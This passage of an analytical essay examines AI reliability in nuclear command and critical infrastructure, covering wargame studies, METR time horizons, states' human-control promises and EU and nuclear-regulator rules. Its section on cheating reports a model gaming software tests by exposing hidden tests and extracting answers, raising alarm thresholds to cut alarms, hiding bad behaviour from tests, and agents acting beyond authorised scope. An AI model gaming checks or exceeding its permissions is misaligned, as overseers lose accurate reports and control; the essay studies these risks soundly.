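Few tests compare the models with people. AI Frontiers quotes, and describes as accurate, a newspaper headline saying the models were "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support that comparison. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is not a fair baseline either, because real leaders faced real deaths and the models were playing a game. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with details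 of the scenario. A similar comparison for nuclear decisions would need experts to play Payne's game, or to answer the benchmark's questions several times, since people may be inconsistent too.

AI Frontiers also argues that the subject is a distraction, because no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Payne agrees about the launch decision. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos. But he added that models already help with military decisions by advising human strategists and shaping their discussions, and he expects this to increase as models improve.

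Payne's reply is convincing but limited. A leader may never see a model's recommendation, but could see three options that a staff officer chose from a model's list of six. If the model readily includes a nuclear threat, that threat may reach the leader as an ordinary option. Jensen and colleagues worry that such tools could make nuclear threats seem more normal.

None of these tests measured that effect, however. They recorded a model's choices, and nobody in them had to use its advice. A better experiment would give some teams of officers a model and others only their usual staff, then compare the options the teams presented. Officers might discard the reckless suggestions, or they might accept most of what the model writes because they are short of time.

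### Half the time and four times in five

Most tests of AI reliability do not involve weapons. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five.

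The 50 per cent horizon has grown quickly. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. A news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The article takes its figures from another outlet, and they presumably refer to the 50 per cent horizon, METR's usual headline figure. The article also reports that the models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

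The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that cites METR's report. At the same ratio, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 7 hours. With an 80 per cent chance of completing each task, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 11 per cent.

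Neither figure says anything about a failure rate of one in a million. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.81. The next table extends the curve to higher success rates.

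| Success rate | Length of task on GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 99.9999% | 0.0004 seconds |

The last row is absurd because nobody does a task in under a thousandth of a second. The curve describes tasks that models sometimes complete and sometimes fail, and it has no data on rare failures. METR's test suite is also too small to provide such data. It has 228 tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so eight runs of each would make about 1,800 attempts. Even if a model passed every one, the rule of three would show only that it fails less than about once in 600 attempts.

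On the same curve, GPT-5's horizon would have to double about 22 times before a model failed only one 25-minute task in a million. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take less than seven years. This estimate assumes that both the curve and the trend hold far outside the range that anyone has tested. To confirm that rate, someone would still have to run about 3 million tasks without a failure.

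METR's time horizons also don't distinguish harmless failures from the dangerous ones that matter most in a control room. A model that gives up on a programming task has failed but done no harm. A grid company would want to know how often the model issues a dangerous command, which could be much rarer than ordinary failure.

Even the 50 per cent horizon is becoming hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the test had few tasks left that could show its limits. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

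### Cheating, consistency and control

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) found that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and considered neither figure reliable.

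A program in charge of equipment might find similar shortcuts. If a utility rewarded it for reducing overload alarms, it could improve its score by relieving the overloaded lines or by raising the limit at which the alarm sounds. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, because more serious problems would probably be visible too. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a model that can recognise a test than for a component that can't, such as a valve.

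An average success rate also does not show how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each complete 80 per cent of their tasks. Out of 100 tasks, the first always completes the same 80 and fails the other 20. The second has an 80 per cent chance of success on every attempt at any task. A utility could find the first agent's 20 bad tasks in a trial and give them to people. It could not do this with the second agent, which would have only about a one-in-three chance of completing the same task five times in a row.

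In February 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argued that developers should measure four things separately from an agent's average success: how consistent it is, how well it handles small changes, whether its failures are predictable and how serious they are. They found that recent models had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. Failure rates in benchmarks of this kind are still far higher than a safety engineer would accept.

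AI developers also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope on real systems. This matters for infrastructure because a company may plan to limit an agent only by telling it what not to do. A written instruction to leave the breakers alone is a weak safeguard if the agent has access to them. The company would do better to give the agent an account that can only read data, or to use a runtime-assurance monitor that allows only a short list of approved commands. Those limits would still work if the agent ignored its instructions, provided that it could not change the limits.

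## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons. Some of these statements cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information a leader receives beforehand and the steps that follow. Most plausible uses of AI come before the decision, so statements about the launch decision alone don't cover them.

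### Rules about people

The earliest rules limited which people could order a nuclear attack. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred the Army from dropping another atomic bomb without his express authority. In 1948 he approved a policy that reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. President Eisenhower later made exceptions, authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

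Other Cold War safeguards dealt with the people who handled the weapons. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe, so that a rogue crew or an ally could not use one without a code from higher command. Britain did not fit such locks on its submarines, whose crews can reportedly launch without a code from the government.

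All of these safeguards protect against an unauthorized launch, but not against one that a president orders because of a false warning.

In 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons that required designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a Pentagon definition from that year, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack. A human can be in the loop under this definition even if a machine found the target.

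In nuclear command, "human in the loop" used to mean more. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the human also verified and analysed information from the command system and dealt with technical problems. American officers did this when they rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### Informing, deciding and executing

Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI. Two months later, Britain, France and the United States, three of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), submitted a joint paper to a treaty review conference. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

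The promise covers the warnings and advice a leader receives ("informing") as well as the order and the launch ("executing"). It is less clear what "critical" covers. Software has determined for decades which heat signals raise an alert, and if that counts as a critical action, the three states may already have been breaking their promise when they made it. They presumably think that having officers review the alerts is enough human involvement.

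The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so a program may not start or end a nuclear attack by itself. Including termination goes beyond guarding against an accidental launch, because a program that could only stop launches could not start a war.

The State Department included the clause in a 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI but later removed it, as the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, noted in a speech in July 2026. In 2024, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul military AI summit's "Blueprint for Action", which included similar wording.

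In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is valuable because it came from two nuclear rivals rather than three allies. But it doesn't cover the steps that inform the decision or carry it out.

Congress addressed a different stage in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it American policy that the use of AI should not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Under that principle, a person has to act after the president has decided, for example by turning a key. The principle does not cover the warning the president relied on to decide.

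The Trump administration returned to the broader wording in its May 2026 report to the next NPT review conference, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Omitting the words "all actions critical to" may broaden the promise, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical, but it may also narrow it, because one person somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy it. Two months earlier, Admiral Correll had told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the mission of US Strategic Command. The two statements are compatible if officers still check what the software produces, but the promise sets no standard for how thorough those checks must be.

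### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "reliability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

The objection is partly fair, since states can agree on an undefined phrase and mean different things by it. But Russia's own wording is no more precise. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, Russia states that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's leaders. That wording could describe a president who studies raw sensor data, or a version of Perimeter in which machinery checks the conditions and a small crew then launches.

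China's white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Bearing responsibility is different from making the decision, since a commander could be responsible for an automatic system he had switched on months earlier.

India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This might cover putting forces on alert or moving warheads as well as using them. In October an Indian delegate told a UN committee that humans should take "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The second statement is narrower and uses "should" instead of "will", though these differences may reflect drafting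 rather than policy.

Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", the concept Russia rejects, and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Through the Seoul blueprint, Pakistan has also endorsed human involvement in informing those decisions.

Israel and North Korea have made no known promise of this kind. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and explaining who controls them would mean acknowledging them. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. This may mean that officers have standing orders to launch, rather than that a computer would do it, but in either case no leader would have to decide at the time.

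### One warning under each promise

Suppose a model combines satellite and radar data, discards the tracks it classifies as harmless, and reports fifty incoming missiles to a president. It then lists three responses and recommends the first. No officer has looked at the raw data or considered other options. The president chooses the first response, and a second program sends the order to missiles that launch without a crew.

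A person made the decision, so the promises differ in how they apply to what happened before and after it. The table is based on a literal reading of each promise, but a government might interpret its own more strictly.

| Promise | Warning and options from software alone | Launch without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Arguably allowed | Arguably allowed |
| Britain, France and the US, August 2022 | Forbidden, if these steps are "critical" | Forbidden |
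| US and China, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Allowed | Against US policy |
| China, 2025 | Arguably allowed, if a person is responsible | Depends on what "human control" means |
| US, May 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| India, October 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pakistan | Depends on "meaningful" | Arguably allowed |

If an officer also glanced at the model's report for eight seconds and pressed "confirm", the warning might satisfy even the strictest wording, although the experiments on supervision suggest that such a check may catch few errors. The old two-person rule sets a better test, which none of the recent promises includes. It counts a second person only if he or she can detect a mistake, so an officer who sees only the model's report would not count.

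Lowther and McGiffin, who proposed an American dead hand, argue that a president who selects responses in peacetime has already made the decision. The 2024 US–China statement does not clearly rule out their proposal, because it doesn't specify when the human has to decide. The 2022 joint paper is much harder to reconcile with it, because the paper's promise of human control also covers the warning and the launch.

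### Resolution 80/23

In 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, has four operative paragraphs. In them the Assembly:

1. demands that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI;
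2. urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use;
3. stresses the need to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures;
4. puts the subject on the agenda for its next annual session.

The resolution's first paragraph is broader than any of the national promises, because it covers the whole command system, not just a decision or the actions critical to it. The Assembly also names automation bias, false output from AI and shorter response times among its concerns. However, General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states, and the second paragraph asks governments to share information only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

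The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that voted against it as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. None of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted for it.

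Britain and France opposed the resolution although it quotes their 2022 promise with approval. One likely reason is that it begins with the statement that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for states that rely on these weapons for deterrence. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a wider resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, while Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one.

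A vote against resolution 80/23 is therefore poor evidence that a state wants AI to launch its weapons. The votes against it do show that the governments who would have to publish these policies have not accepted the request. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

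Mexico was still promoting the initiative in November 2026, when its foreign minister spoke about it in Madrid, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). There appears to be no public report of a successor resolution, although the subject was on the Assembly's agenda.

### The summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes the account each government published afterwards. China said that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear command. The Chinese sentence resembles the 2024 agreement but is vaguer, since it covers all AI and does not name a decision that people must make.

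Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agree to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The dialogue could cover AI in nuclear command, but the three leaders have not committed to discussing it.

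### Why outsiders cannot check

The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no means of verifying a promise of human control. Arms-control inspectors have mostly counted objects. Under New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces until February 2026, each side could check the other's declared missiles and bombers through satellite pictures and visits to bases. A promise of human control is harder to check because it concerns what people and software in a command post would do in the few minutes available for a launch decision, which may never arise.

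Even if inspectors could enter the room during an exercise, they would see only an officer reading a screen and pressing a button. They would struggle to tell whether the officer had carefully compared two sources of data or simply accepted the model's output. Reading the code would help, but a state could disguise it, as Lin argues. Staff could also install a different version after the inspectors left, or turn on an automatic mode only in a crisis.

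Governments have good reasons to keep inspectors out. An enemy could use a precise description of how officers and software divide the work to choose which data to corrupt and which people to kill first. A state may also want its rivals to be unsure whether it uses automation. It can deny doing so in order to look responsible, or hint at it to make its threats more frightening, as Russia may have done with Perimeter.

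Checking is easier within a country. Auditors and legislators with security clearances can examine the software and question the crews, as GAO did after the American false alarms. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. A government could use a secret audit to find out whether its own forces were keeping its promise, though the audit would not reassure a rival.

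### From a promise to a procedure

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes that every nuclear-armed state examine its use of AI through fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic assessments of how well nuclear weapons and the systems around them resist accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that both assumptions may fail for AI, and that reviewers should also examine AI used in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations.

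A government can start such a review alone and keep the results secret. The main difficulty is timing. If reviews took place every five years and a supplier updated its model every three months, the military could use about 20 versions between reviews. Reviewers would need to decide in advance which changes require a new review, and someone would have to keep the military from installing those changes until they had been reviewed.

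The Federation of American Scientists' proposed risk-assessment framework is more specific about testing. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts, using data like those it would receive in service. They would also watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software and its users. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would put the framework into practice.

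The tests with operators are probably the most useful part, because they could measure how often officers catch a particular model's mistakes. But the proposal sets no failure rate that would keep a system out of service. Strategic Command would also help judge tools that its own commanders want, which is a reason to give outside reviewers the final say.

The Arms Control Association has a project on "firebreaks", deliberate gaps between AI and the launch of a weapon. Its 2024 paper recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so a person has to carry the result from one to the other. Kimball adds in his speech that this separation should be physical, and that states should not let AI select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones during a war.

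A firebreak would prevent a warning model from sending a launch order if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it, because the two systems would not be connected. A firebreak is also easier to inspect than human judgement, although inspectors could not rule out a hidden connection elsewhere. But it does little about a false warning that people believe, because an officer who copies the model's report into the second system copies the error too. To prevent this, the officer would need separate data and permission to refuse.

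Confidence-building measures try to improve communication between rivals rather than change the software. War on the Rocks describes how the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to open centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. The new US–Chinese channel for AI incidents could work similarly. If a faulty model caused American bombers to start their engines, as a faulty chip did in 1980, Washington could use the channel to explain the error to Beijing.

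The other side may not believe a message saying that bombers are responding to a fault, since a state preparing an attack would claim the same thing. The message is more credible if the two sides already exchange routine messages and the other side can see that the bombers stay on the ground. But these measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under an agreement called the Vienna Document.

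Advance notice of missile launches would be a modest first step. The United States and Russia have agreed to give each other such notice, as have China and Russia, but the United States and China have not. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) considers a three-way agreement one of the more feasible results of the Shenzhen summit, especially since China voluntarily announced its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. Notices would help warning officers, and any software they used, to recognise harmless launches without anyone having to disclose how that software works. The notices would have to reach the people watching the radar, which did not happen when Norway launched a rocket in 1995.

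### The case for flexibility

Governments may prefer loose promises because nobody yet knows which uses of AI will prove dangerous. A detailed ban could block software that reduces false alarms, and a rule written for today's language models might not suit later systems. According to War on the Rocks, this uncertainty and the possible military advantages are likely to make great powers reluctant to accept any limits on AI development. A state that accepted strict limits would also have to trust rivals whose compliance it could not check.

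Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks such obstacles are real but often overstated. It argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. They absorb it slowly enough that the capabilities covered by an agreement made now would still be changing for years, not months. Involving private companies may even help, because some of their testing standards are already public and negotiators could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

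If armed forces adopt AI slowly, rules are less likely to go out of date soon, but a government may still want to keep its options open. It could argue that slow adoption gives it time to learn before accepting any rules. But if it waits until a warning centre has replaced its old software and retrained its staff around a model, removing the model will be expensive, and officials will have a reason to interpret the promise of human control in a way that lets them keep the model.

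Governments that want flexibility have more reason to object to rules about particular technologies than to rules about the human check. A government could require at least one officer to assess the sensor data without seeing the model's conclusion before a warning reaches the president, and still change the model as often as it liked. The rule would use some of the warning time, and the officer would sometimes be wrong, but auditors could test whether the armed forces were following it.

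## What infrastructure regulators require

Regulators of civilian infrastructure can inspect control rooms, demand records and fine companies, so they can enforce rules on AI more easily than states can check each other's nuclear promises. So far, these regulators have mostly told companies how to develop, supervise and back up an AI system, and have seldom specified a maximum failure rate.

### Advice from nine agencies

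In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI in operational technology (OT). CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) was written with the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It has four principles:

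1. Understand AI. Companies should learn its particular risks, check that the developer built it securely and train their staff.
2. Consider whether the plant needs it. An established technology may do the job with less complexity.
3. Set up governance and testing. Companies should decide who is responsible for what, and test the system before and after it enters service.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Operators need to be able to notice a failure and carry on without the AI.

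The guidance is voluntary, but after an accident a court or an insurer might ask a company why it had ignored the advice.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they think "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. They expect companies to use language models mainly in business networks, and to use simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. A language model that summarises overnight alarms for an engineer makes no safety decision, but its summary could still leave out an important alarm.

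In their guidance, the agencies keep people responsible for physical safety and advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear themselves. This is better advice than only asking for human review, because it gives the reviewer a way to discover an error.

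The agencies prefer that the plant push readings out to the AI, with no standing connection from the AI back into the plant. Companies should test the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in the working plant. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. NSA (2025) says in its summary that companies should use AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

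None of this includes a failure rate. The agencies want companies to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. But they give no rate for either kind of error in their fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures. The example limits the model to 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth, but it requires only that false alarms be "rare" and sets no limit on missed failures.

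Two other recommendations could make reliability harder to establish. The agencies encourage companies to keep updating their models with new data, although each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. They also suggest that experienced companies can replace fixed safety limits with software that detects unusual patterns. Such software may catch subtler faults, but these companies would lose the simple monitor that runtime assurance depends on.

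### What counts as high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it does not apply to nuclear command.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Article 15 requires the provider to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must state how accurate the system is and how that was measured, and make the system resilient to faults and attacks, for example with a backup. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. The Act also requires the provider to help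 them stay aware of automation bias, though in Skitka's experiments training about the bias removed only part of it.

Providers of stand-alone infrastructure systems check their own compliance and need no outside approval first. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

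Some existing systems may remain exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus also clarifies their grace period. In general, a system already in service when the duties begin becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline. It is unclear whether retraining a model on another year of data would count as a significant change.

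The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of which AI systems are high-risk, based on guidelines that it still describes as draft. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but a model that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not, because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

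Software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk either. The Commission reasons that the software is only one of several precautions and that a false warning would not itself cause an outage. This overlooks the risk of a missed warning. FirstEnergy's alarms were also only one of several precautions, and their silent failure contributed to the 2003 blackout.

The European Commission's examples are also hard to apply consistently. AI that detects unusual patterns in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. But on the same page, AI that detects unusual patterns for a grid operator to check is not high-risk, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A company could describe the same product either way. The Commission says the examples are not exhaustive and may change.

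### Grids and reactors

The grid-reliability body NERC has been more concerned with AI's demand for electricity than with its use in running the grid. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level, calls for essential action on the risks that large computing loads pose to the grid. It does not cover AI in control rooms.

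NERC's view of AI in operations is broadly favourable. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, an article from a company that sells compliance services, reports that NERC told the US Department of Energy that AI can support grid operations, planning and security. NERC also promised to monitor the risks, including higher electricity demand and a greater need for cybersecurity. Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, covered AI in grid operations and ways to reduce its risks in a March talk for the industry.

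NERC does not appear to have a mandatory standard specifically for AI in control rooms, but its existing standards apply whatever software a company uses. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. They must also have a monitor that alerts control-room staff if the alarm software stops working, a safeguard FirstEnergy lacked. The monitor would detect an AI alarm system that had crashed, but probably not one that was running normally and had missed a problem.

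In September 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The principles start from established safety engineering and add advice on human factors, system design, maintenance over the AI's lifetime and documentation. Under the principles, precautions should depend on how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. They are not binding and set no maximum failure rate for AI.

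Older rules are more demanding. At conventional American power reactors, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, which leaves little room for a model that adjusts the reactor's power by itself. Owners must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for any change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident. An owner who cannot estimate how often a model fails would struggle to show that the increase is minimal, although the NRC accepts qualitative arguments for some less important digital equipment.

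The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) comes closest to setting a reliability figure. Its safety principles advise against claiming that even a simple system with redundant parts will suffer a common-cause failure less than once in 100,000 demands. Claims for complex or novel systems should be more modest. For important software, ONR expects good development practice and a separate, independent examination of the finished product, which can include statistical testing. These expectations limit the reliability a company may claim for a trained model, but they don't set a minimum the model must meet.

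### Standards for AI in safety equipment

IEC 61508 was not written for trained models, and its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest safety levels.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, was a first attempt to fill the gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements.

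Its successor, TS 22440, will set some requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as requirements to use together with existing functional-safety standards. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on its draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, a research paper from October 2026, still describes the specification as under development.

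The hydrogen paper also explains how engineers would use the scheme. They first assign the AI to one of six usage levels, which range from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions as part of a safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two and restricted the AI's behaviour. They then consider the type of AI technology and whether existing safety methods can cope with it. At level D they can rely on those methods, and the model may even keep learning while in service. The paper's recommended design also includes a backup that uses no AI.

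This gives companies a good reason to keep AI out of the safety function. But an unreliable model outside it can still reduce safety by triggering the conventional protection more often. If the protection fails once in 1,000 demands, a model that increases demands from one a year to ten raises the expected accident rate tenfold.

### A model that sets the chlorine dose

Suppose a European water company trains a model to control chlorine at a treatment plant. Every five minutes, the model reads the water's flow, temperature and cloudiness, and the chlorine left after treatment, then adjusts the dosing pump. Too little chlorine could let dangerous microbes survive, and too much could make people ill.

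The company might call this performance optimisation, because the model is meant to save chemicals. The model would probably still be classed as high-risk, since a wrong dose could endanger health. The company would have a better argument if a separate system could stop unsafe water from leaving the plant, because the Commission accepted a similar argument for gas pipelines.

Stopping the pump would not leave the plant in a safe state, because untreated water would keep flowing. The plant needs a conventional controller that can take over the dosing, and an independent chlorine sensor that can close the outlet. With the outlet closed, customers could use stored water for some hours while staff found the fault.

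If the company treats the model as high-risk and also follows the voluntary guidance, it would need roughly this evidence.

| Evidence | Where the demand comes from | Binding in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison with a simpler controller | 2025 guidance | No |
| An analysis of how dosing could go wrong | AI Act | From December 2027 |
| Proof that the training data suit the plant, including storms and cold weather | AI Act | From December 2027 |
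| The model's accuracy and how the company measured it | AI Act | From December 2027 |
| Results from a test rig, then from the working plant | 2025 guidance | Testing will be, but not this sequence |
| Expected false positives and false negatives | 2025 guidance | Not as a separate item |
| A network plan showing who can reach the pump | 2025 guidance | Cybersecurity will be, but not this plan |
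| Trained supervisors who can stop the model | AI Act and guidance | From December 2027 |
| Thresholds for switching to the conventional controller, and records of drills | 2025 guidance | A robust design will be, but not these details |
| Logs of what the model read and did | AI Act and guidance | From December 2027 |
| The failure rate of the independent outlet valve | IEC 61508 | Only if another rule or a contract requires it |

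The company would need to adapt two parts of the guidance. The model cannot work through a one-way link because it has to send commands to the pump, so the company should probably run it inside the plant's own network. An operator also could not sensibly approve 288 changes a day, so the company could let the model adjust the dose within a narrow range and require approval for anything outside it.

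All this evidence still would not show whether the model was reliable enough. Suppose the company declares that 99.9 per cent of doses are within 10 per cent of the ideal. The model makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so about 105 doses would fall outside that range. The declared accuracy would be the same whether all of those doses were harmless or a few were dangerous.

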